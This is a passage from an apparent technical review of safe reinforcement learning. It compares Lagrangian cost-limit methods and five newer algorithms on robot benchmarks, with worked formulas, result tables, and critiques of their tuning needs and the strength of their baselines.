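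A running robot with a cost of 10 in every episode would produce no such noise. The same step size can therefore be steady on a speed-limit task and jittery on a navigation task. Lowering it to reduce the jitter also slows the response on the speed-limit task.

Training runs still vary on flat ground. On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 25, the PID update's average cost across ten seeds was 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3, so some of those policies must have exceeded the limit even though the task and settings were identical.

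### Should the limit itself vary by task?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* uses a limit of 5 for running robots, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button, on the grounds that a single limit would be too loose on easy tasks and too tight on hard ones. The next table compares these limits with its test of a uniform limit of 20, for PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost:

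| Task | Task-specific limit | Return at that limit | Return at a limit of 20 | Cost at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | 20.8 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | 19.5 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | 19.7 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | 19.8 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | 18.5 |

Quadrupling the limit for the running robots raised their returns by at most 7%, while the tighter limit cut returns by 62% on Push and 71% on Button. The paper describes the drop on those two tasks as a collapse to near zero for all four methods it compared, which is a slight overstatement for PPO-Lagrangian. The multiplier kept cost between 18.5 and 20.8 on all six tasks, but the tasks differed in how much reward could be earned at that cost.

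This is a good reason to vary the limit when comparing algorithms, but on a real robot the limit should depend on how much harm an unsafe event does. Hitting a fragile object doesn't become more acceptable because the buttons are hard to reach. If the return is close to zero at the limit that safety requires, the robot isn't ready for the task.

Spoor and colleagues recommend at least two limits per task, one from a steep part of the frontier and one from a flat part:

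| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 20 and 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 15 and 40 |
| PointButton1 | 50 and 150 |
| PointPush1 | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, speed limit | 5 and 400 |

The usual limit of 25 isn't on the list for any task. Finding the listed limits took 250 training runs per task. A shared benchmark needs those runs only once, but an engineer with a new robot would have to repeat them, which is as much work as tuning a fixed multiplier. A researcher who chooses limits after seeing results could also pick the ones that a favoured method happens to meet. Testing every method at several published limits makes this harder.

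### Sensitive settings and steady costs

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* says that one problem with these methods is that different tasks need different hyperparameters. But Tomilin and colleagues describe cost in the CRAX sweep as "largely insensitive to these choices".

Part of the disagreement is about what "sensitive" refers to. Spoor and colleagues mean sensitivity to the value of a fixed λ. An automatic update instead keeps adjusting λ until cost reaches the limit, so a poor setting mostly affects how long that takes and how much return the robot loses. This fits the CRAX sweep, where the settings affected PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Push far more than its cost.

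Training length probably accounts for some of the rest. The CRAX sweep on Goal ran for 300 million steps, compared with 35 million for Spoor and colleagues and 10 million for most of SafePO's runs. A multiplier that needs 11 million steps to rise by 1 can settle within 300 million steps but not within 10 million.

Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one required. This would probably fix the gradient update's small overshoots, as it would for the PID version in CRAX. It would not have brought their own PID version within the limit on PointGoal1, where training with a limit of 10 still gave a cost of 27.5.

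## Which newer methods need less tuning?

Five methods from late 2025 and 2026 are designed to fix the weaknesses of the established ones, mainly the slow multiplier and the return that robots lose when they meet cost limits. All five still need tuning. Each replaces a troublesome setting with one or more new ones, which helps only if the new settings need less attention than the old one.

Structural Dual Adaptation has the best record of the five newer methods. With a single configuration, it met the cost limit on five speed-limit tasks and in 18 settings of a video game. It wasn't tested on Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, where established methods fail most often. Three of the other methods used hyperparameters that differed between tasks or robots. The fifth, SB-TRPO, used the same hyperparameter value throughout but doesn't let an engineer choose a cost limit.

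### Changing how the multiplier responds

The ordinary Lagrange multiplier λ is a running total of past violations, so it lags behind the cost. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the running total with a fresh calculation after every batch of episodes. Their method, SDLA, picks the λ between 0 and 10 that minimises

$$\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{(R_i - \lambda C_i)/\tau}\Big) + \lambda\,(d - \bar{C}) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta}.$$

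Here $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the return and cost of episode $i$, $M$ is the number of episodes, and $\bar{C}$ is their average cost. The new settings are τ, β and the cap of 10. A short numerical search finds the minimum, so λ needs no step size. Unless λ hits 0 or the cap, the answer satisfies

$$\lambda = \beta\,\big(\bar{C} + m(\lambda) - d\big),$$

where $m(\lambda)$ is a second average of the episode costs, weighted towards episodes that still have a high return after the penalty.

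If every episode has the same cost, the two averages are equal and λ = β × (2 × cost − limit). With a limit of 25 and the default β of 0.1, the penalty starts once the cost exceeds 12.5, half the limit. λ is 2.5 at a cost of 25 and reaches its cap at a cost of 62.5.

Like the proportional term in PID control, the formula has no memory and does not force the cost to settle at the limit. The cost settles wherever the formula produces the multiplier that the task requires. In the equal-cost case, a task that requires λ = 1 settles at a cost of 17.5, and one that requires λ = 3 settles at 27.5, which exceeds the limit.

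Yu and colleagues prove that, for problems with a finite number of states and actions and under certain conditions, the method finds the constrained optimum exactly if β equals the correct multiplier divided by the weighted cost $m$. The correct multiplier differs between tasks, so no single β is exactly right for all of them. A default β that complies on many tasks does so by leaving some of the budget unused. On the five speed-limit tasks, for example, SDLA's average costs were between 14 and 20.

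(The published algorithm uses discounted returns and costs in this calculation. With a discount of 0.99 and evenly spread unsafe steps, the penalty wouldn't start until an episode contained about 125 of them. The measured costs were far lower, so the code probably uses undiscounted totals.)

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the running total and add a second penalty that acts immediately. The size of this penalty depends on how sensitive cost is to changes in the policy network's weights. Let $g$ be the predicted cost minus the limit, and $\nabla g$ its gradient. The shortest change to the weights that would bring the policy back to the limit has a length of about $g / \lVert \nabla g \rVert$, so a steep cost needs only a small move. CSPO builds this into the multiplier:

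$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0, g)}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The constant ε prevents division by zero. The main new setting, α, lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the violation that one correction is meant to remove.

Suppose the cost is 20 over the limit and α is 0.3. The correction adds 1.5 to the multiplier if the gradient has length 2, but only 0.06 if it has length 10. In both cases, one full correction would lower the predicted cost by 6, or 30% of the excess. The actual reduction differs because training spreads the correction over many small gradient steps that also optimize the reward. When the policy meets the limit, the extra term is zero and CSPO works like PPO-Lagrangian.

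Belouadah and colleagues count α as their only additional parameter. But the gradient is noisy, so they also clip the correction's weight between two bounds and smooth it over time, which adds three more numbers to choose.

### Doing without a multiplier

A running total works badly with a limit of zero. Cost can't be negative, so λ can only rise, and the result depends heavily on its starting value. CPO's policy nearly always exceeds a limit of zero, so most of its updates are recovery steps that ignore reward.

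The method in *SB-TRPO* reserves a fixed share of each update for safety and uses the rest for reward. It estimates the lowest cost $c_k^*$ that the policy could reach within the trust region, then requires the new policy to achieve a share β of that reduction:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big).$$

This β, the "safety bias", is unrelated to SDLA's β. If the current cost is 40 and the lowest reachable cost is 30, a β of 0.75 requires a cost of at most 32.5. Setting β to 1 gives an update very close to CPO's.

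The practical algorithm calculates the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise the predicted cost by 4 and the cost step would lower it by 10. To lower it by 7.5, the mixture has to be 82% cost step and 18% reward step. If the reward step already lowers cost enough, the algorithm uses that step alone.

For problems with finitely many states, the researchers prove that the ideal update eventually reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest return available at that cost, for any β strictly between 0 and 1. On the simulated robots, however, higher values of β made the final policy safer but reduced its reward. The method also always pushes cost towards the lowest achievable level, so an engineer can't set a higher limit, such as 25, even when that cost would be acceptable.

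A third approach treats each unsafe step as a chance that the episode ends there. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the simulator carry on as normal, but the learning algorithm gives less weight to everything from the unsafe step onwards. After a step with cost $c$, the assumed chance of continuing is

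$$p = e^{-kc},$$

and the algorithm multiplies both the reward for that step and the discount on later steps by $p$. (The paper writes λ for the steepness $k$, which is a fixed number and not a Lagrange multiplier.) With $k$ = 0.2, one step with a cost of 1 reduces the value of that step and everything after it by 18%. After five such steps, the reduction is 63%.

Unsafe behaviour reduces the robot's future reward, so the algorithm can often work without a multiplier. Adding a constant bonus, η, to every step strengthens this effect because a robot that survives longer collects more of it. If the reward is 1 minus the effort a movement takes, the 1 already acts as this bonus.

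This method constrains a survival probability, which can differ greatly from average cost. Suppose 90% of episodes have no cost and the other 10% have a cost of 100 each. The average is 10. If the bad episodes cost 1,000 each instead, the average rises to 100, but the survival probability, ignoring the discount, is about 0.90 in both cases because the bad episodes contribute almost nothing to it. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in general, fixing the survival probability does not limit average cost. They also identify a pattern of costs for which a limit on one is equivalent to a limit on the other. Ant and HalfCheetah came closest to this pattern.

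The two off-policy versions are AS-SAC, which is based on SAC, and VT-MPO, which is based on MPO, an algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. VT-MPO was generally more cautious. AS-SAC could earn more reward, but its results varied more between seeds.

### Suggesting safer actions during training

In off-policy Lagrangian methods, cost often swings above and below the limit. Liu and colleagues try to reduce these swings with SGPC, which adds a second source of pressure based on the cost critic.

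When the critic predicts a cost above the limit, the algorithm tries a number of small random changes to the policy's action. It selects the change $\Delta a$ that minimises

$$w\,\lVert \Delta a \rVert_1 + \max\big(0,\; Q_c(s, a + \Delta a) - \hat{g} - d\big).$$

The first term is the size of the change, summed over all the robot's motors and multiplied by a weight $w$. The second is the predicted excess cost, corrected by $\hat{g}$ for the critic's average error. Training then moves the policy towards the safer action. The robot never executes the altered action, so SGPC is not a safety layer.

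Suppose the predicted excess is 10, and a change to the action of total size 0.5 would cut it to 4. With $w$ = 1, the score falls from 10 to 4.5 and the algorithm accepts the change. With $w$ = 20, the score would rise to 14, so the algorithm keeps the original action and gives the policy no guidance. The right weight depends on the scale of the cost and on the robot. The same change per motor counts four times as much on Ant, which has eight motors, as on Point, which has two controls.

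### Settings and results side by side

| Method and source | New settings | Same values on all tasks? | Cost limit and seeds | How the baselines were set | Cost and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDLA, Yu and colleagues | τ = 1, β = 0.1, cap of 10 on λ | Yes | 25 on five speed-limit tasks; 5 or 50 in 18 game settings; five seeds | OmniSafe versions; mostly three archived runs per game setting | Cost of 14 to 20 on the speed-limit tasks, return of 3,200 on Ant; within the limit in all game settings |
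| CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues | α, two bounds, a smoothing factor, ε | No: α = 0.3 for navigation, 0.85 for speed limits | 25 on nine tasks; five seeds | One set of values per method for all nine tasks | Cost of 4.8 to 24.5; return of 3,232 on Ant and 23.8 on Point's goal task |
| *SB-TRPO* | β = 0.75 | Yes, after a search from 0.6 to 0.9 | No limit, aims for zero; seven tasks; five seeds | SafePO defaults with the limit set to 0 | Cost of 0 to 18; 66% to 100% of episodes without any cost |
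| Decision horizons, Milosevic and colleagues | Steepness $k$ = 0.2, bonus η | No: physical limits differ between walking models | Limits on speed, forces and muscle use; three seeds | Original code of the rival walking method | Walking about as human-like as the rival's; mixed results on Safety-Gymnasium |
| SGPC, Liu and colleagues | Weight $w$, size and number of trial changes | No: 16 trial changes for running, 64 for navigation | 25, with further tests at 15 and 5; five seeds | Included the Lagrangian versions of SAC and TD3 that SGPC builds on | Fewer violations than those methods, with similar or better returns |

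SDLA's clearest advantage is during training. It exceeded the cost limit in 6.7% of updates on Ant and 13.0% on Walker2d, compared with 38.7% and 41.7% for PPO-Lagrangian. Its average overshoot was also 94% lower on Ant and 71% lower on Walker2d. SDLA's multiplier was less steady, changing more than ten times as much per update, because it made larger adjustments in response to the cost.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether starting the penalty early fully explains their method's results. They ran a version that starts the penalty at half the limit but leaves out the average cost $\bar{C}$. On Ant, its cost was 25.5, just over the limit, and it exceeded the limit in 25% of updates. On Swimmer, its final cost was within the limit, but it exceeded the limit in 74% of updates, compared with 27% for the full method. The average cost therefore also contributes to the full method's results.

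CSPO recovers from violations quickly. On Point's goal task, it took an average of 3.1 updates to get back under the limit, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian, and on Hopper it took 2.3 compared with 20.7. But it didn't always have fewer violations. On Point's button task, Belouadah and colleagues counted 104 for CSPO and 83 for PPO-Lagrangian, and on Ant both had about 122. APPO, an older method that adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah.

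Decision horizons gave mixed results on Safety-Gymnasium. With fixed values of $k$, AS-SAC either broke the cost limit on Car's button task or earned almost no reward. On Point's goal task, neither version met the limit after a million steps, but after three million AS-SAC earned a return of 18.1 at a cost of 23.3. CSPO returned 23.8 but used ten million steps. The standard deviation of AS-SAC's cost was 11.4, so some runs probably broke the limit.

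### Do the new settings carry over?

Yu and colleagues varied β from 0.1 upwards and also tested a version without the quadratic term. Final costs were all between 10 and 20, and returns were between 3,086 and 3,200. With τ set to 1, 1.5 and 2, the cost was about 20 each time. These results are encouraging, but they all come from Ant, a task on which ordinary PPO-Lagrangian also met the cost limit.

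SDLA's insensitivity to τ is unsurprising on a running robot. The exponential gives an episode that scores 10 points higher than another about 22,000 times as much weight at τ = 1 and about 150 times as much at τ = 2. With gaps that large, the best episode almost entirely determines the weighted average at either setting. Returns on Ant are around 3,200, so gaps of 10 points between episodes are probably common. Returns on some navigation tasks are below 10, so τ could matter more there.

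A bigger concern for navigation is how much costs vary between episodes. Suppose all episodes earn the same return, but half have no cost and half have a cost of 70, for an average of 35. Unless λ is close to zero, the weighted average gives almost no weight to the high-cost episodes, so $m$ is about 0 and the formula gives λ = 0.1 × (35 + 0 − 25) = 1. A task that needs a multiplier of 1 would therefore settle at an average cost of 35, which is well over the limit and twice the 17.5 of the equal-cost case. Random layouts produce this sort of spread. SDLA met the limit on HASARD, the video game in Yu and colleagues' tests, which is a partial check because the robot there also has to find its way around. A test on PointGoal2 or CarButton1 with the same settings would be more informative.

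For CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues say that the best α depends on the task. They advise a high value when they expect sudden, large violations, as on the speed-limit tasks, and a low value when violations build up gradually. An engineer therefore has to know in advance which kind of violation a new robot will produce. On Point's goal task, larger values reduced the cost faster but temporarily lowered the reward.

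The paper also offers an automatic rule, which sets α to the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, divided by the limit and capped at 1. With a limit of 25, a cost of 28 gives α = 0.12, and a cost of 50 or more gives α = 1. On eight tasks, this rule controlled cost about as well as fixed values but didn't consistently earn more reward. (The text gives the fixed value on the speed-limit tasks as 0.85, but the comparison's caption says 0.3.) The rule would be the natural choice for someone who wants a single configuration, but the main results use the two fixed values.

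CSPO seems to make the multiplier's starting value and step size matter less. In tests on a few tasks, starting values from 0.001 to 0.05 led to similar final returns and costs, though 0.1 made the robot too cautious. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to both settings. CSPO is easier to tune in this respect because its extra penalty does part of the multiplier's work, but an engineer trades those two settings for at least one new one.

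The researchers chose the value of β in *SB-TRPO* by searching on the same benchmark tasks they use to report results. They conclude that the method isn't overly sensitive to β, but another of their experiments suggests otherwise. In the main results, they estimate each action's effect from complete episodes, without a critic. When they switched to the usual critic-based estimate and kept β at 0.75, the share of episodes without any cost fell from 68% to 51% on PointGoal2 and from 66% to 40% on CarGoal2. Raising β to 0.8 increased the shares to 69% and 62%.

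Changing β by 0.05 moved the share of safe episodes by about 20 percentage points. The appropriate β also changed when another part of the algorithm changed, so a value that worked on seven tasks with one version of the method was not suitable for another version on the same tasks.

Milosevic and colleagues tested values of $k$ from 0.05 to 1.0 on one of their walking models, with only a speed limit. The value mostly affected early training. But they write that their method is "not tuning-free" because of its physical limits. They simulated three models of the human body, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, and limited the walking speed to between 1.085 and 1.315 metres per second, the force on each foot to 1.3 times body weight, and the strain at the joints. They chose these limits through an extensive search for the values that made the gait most similar to human walking.

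The results were most sensitive to the limit on knee torque. The lower-back torque limit was 10 newton metres on the largest model and 80 on the other two, and the 22-muscle model got its best score only after the researchers lowered this limit to 40. A limit that someone adjusts until the robot performs well works as a hyperparameter, even if it has physical units. Its advantage over an abstract penalty weight, such as 0.035, is that an engineer can judge whether a value like 80 newton metres is reasonable for a knee.

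### How strong were the baselines?

Two of the papers tested PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe on some of the same tasks, with a limit of 25, so their baselines can be compared directly. Each entry gives the return, followed by the cost:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian in Yu and colleagues | PPO-Lagrangian in Belouadah and colleagues | SDLA | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,206 at 22.5 | 3,134 at 24.3 | 3,200 at 19.7 | 3,232 at 24.5 |
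| HalfCheetah | 2,940 at 18.7 | 1,841 at 24.6 | 3,027 at 19.8 | 2,008 at 15.5 |
| Hopper | 962 at 14.0 | 607 at 22.6 | 1,682 at 14.7 | 1,692 at 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 65 at 28.0 | 64 at 30.5 | 116 at 20.4 | 91 at 4.8 |

On HalfCheetah, CSPO earned 9% more than the PPO-Lagrangian baseline in its own paper but 32% less than the one in the FOCOPS paper. FOCOPS also beat the PPO-Lagrangian baseline in its own paper, with a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3. On Ant, all four results are within about 3% of each other, so neither method improved the final return. The gains on Hopper and Swimmer are larger and appear in both papers, which makes them more convincing, although Swimmer returns varied widely between seeds for both new methods.

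Part of the difference between the two baselines may come from the PPO settings. Belouadah and colleagues made ten passes over each batch of 20,000 steps in groups of 512, or about 390 gradient steps. SafePO's defaults allow up to 40 passes in groups of 64, or about 12,500 gradient steps. CSPO used the same reduced settings as its rivals, but those settings could still have suited one method better than another.

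Yu and colleagues report ordinary means, while Belouadah and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results. With five seeds, one bad policy makes up a fifth of the data, so the interquartile mean can exclude it entirely. CSPO's costs of 23 to 24.5 on the navigation tasks therefore don't rule out that a seed exceeded the limit.

In Yu and colleagues' other figures for the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Swimmer matches the one in OmniSafe's published table, which suggests that the baseline figures come from the library's default settings. Yu and colleagues tested five of the six speed-limit tasks in that table, leaving out Humanoid, on which TRPO-Lagrangian had failed badly.

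SDLA's results on HASARD look stronger. It met the cost limit in all 18 settings, while PPO with a PID multiplier met it in nine and exceeded it by at most 5% in the other nine. A slightly lower target would probably have fixed those failures, so the difference in reward is more important. SDLA got a higher reward than the PID version in 17 of the 18 settings and had a lower cost in all of them.

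SDLA's consistent gains on both measures suggest that something besides the multiplier may differ between the runs. SDLA's results come from five new runs per setting, while the baselines' come mostly from three archived runs. In the first level of the Armament Burden task, unconstrained PPO scored 9.7 and SDLA scored 19.5. A cost limit can't raise the highest possible return, so PPO must have been stuck at a poor solution. SDLA may have done better because the penalty pushed the robot towards better behaviour, or because the new runs differed in some other way. Rerunning the baselines alongside SDLA would show which explanation is right.

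The baselines in *SB-TRPO* had the opposite problem. Their limit was so strict that some learned almost nothing, so the researchers also ran four baselines with a limit of 15. The next table shows the effect on PointGoal2, where SB-TRPO had no cost in 68% of episodes and a safe reward, which counts unsafe episodes as zero, of 1.6. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO whose trust region contains only safe policies.

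| Method | Zero-cost episodes, limit 0 | Safe reward, limit 0 | Zero-cost episodes, limit 15 | Safe reward, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 82% | −0.18 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 69% | 0.29 |
| RCPO | 85% | −0.01 | 71% | 1.0 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 | 66% | 1.2 |

With the looser limit, RCPO and C-TRPO were about as safe as SB-TRPO and earned most of its safe reward. On Point's pushing task, they earned more than SB-TRPO (0.43 and 0.48, against 0.33), but fewer of their episodes were free of cost. The researchers rightly emphasise that a limit of 15 made the baselines less safe on the easier tasks, and that on Swimmer almost every episode had a violation. A limit of 0 worked poorly on some tasks and a limit of 15 on others, while one value of β did reasonably well on all seven. This is an advantage for SB-TRPO, but a smaller one than the main results suggest.

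SB-TRPO also ran 50 iterations of an approximate solver to calculate each update, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO ran 15. It could make up to 100 attempts to shrink a bad step, compared with 15 for the other two. Some of its lead may come from these more accurate updates, which the older methods could have used too.
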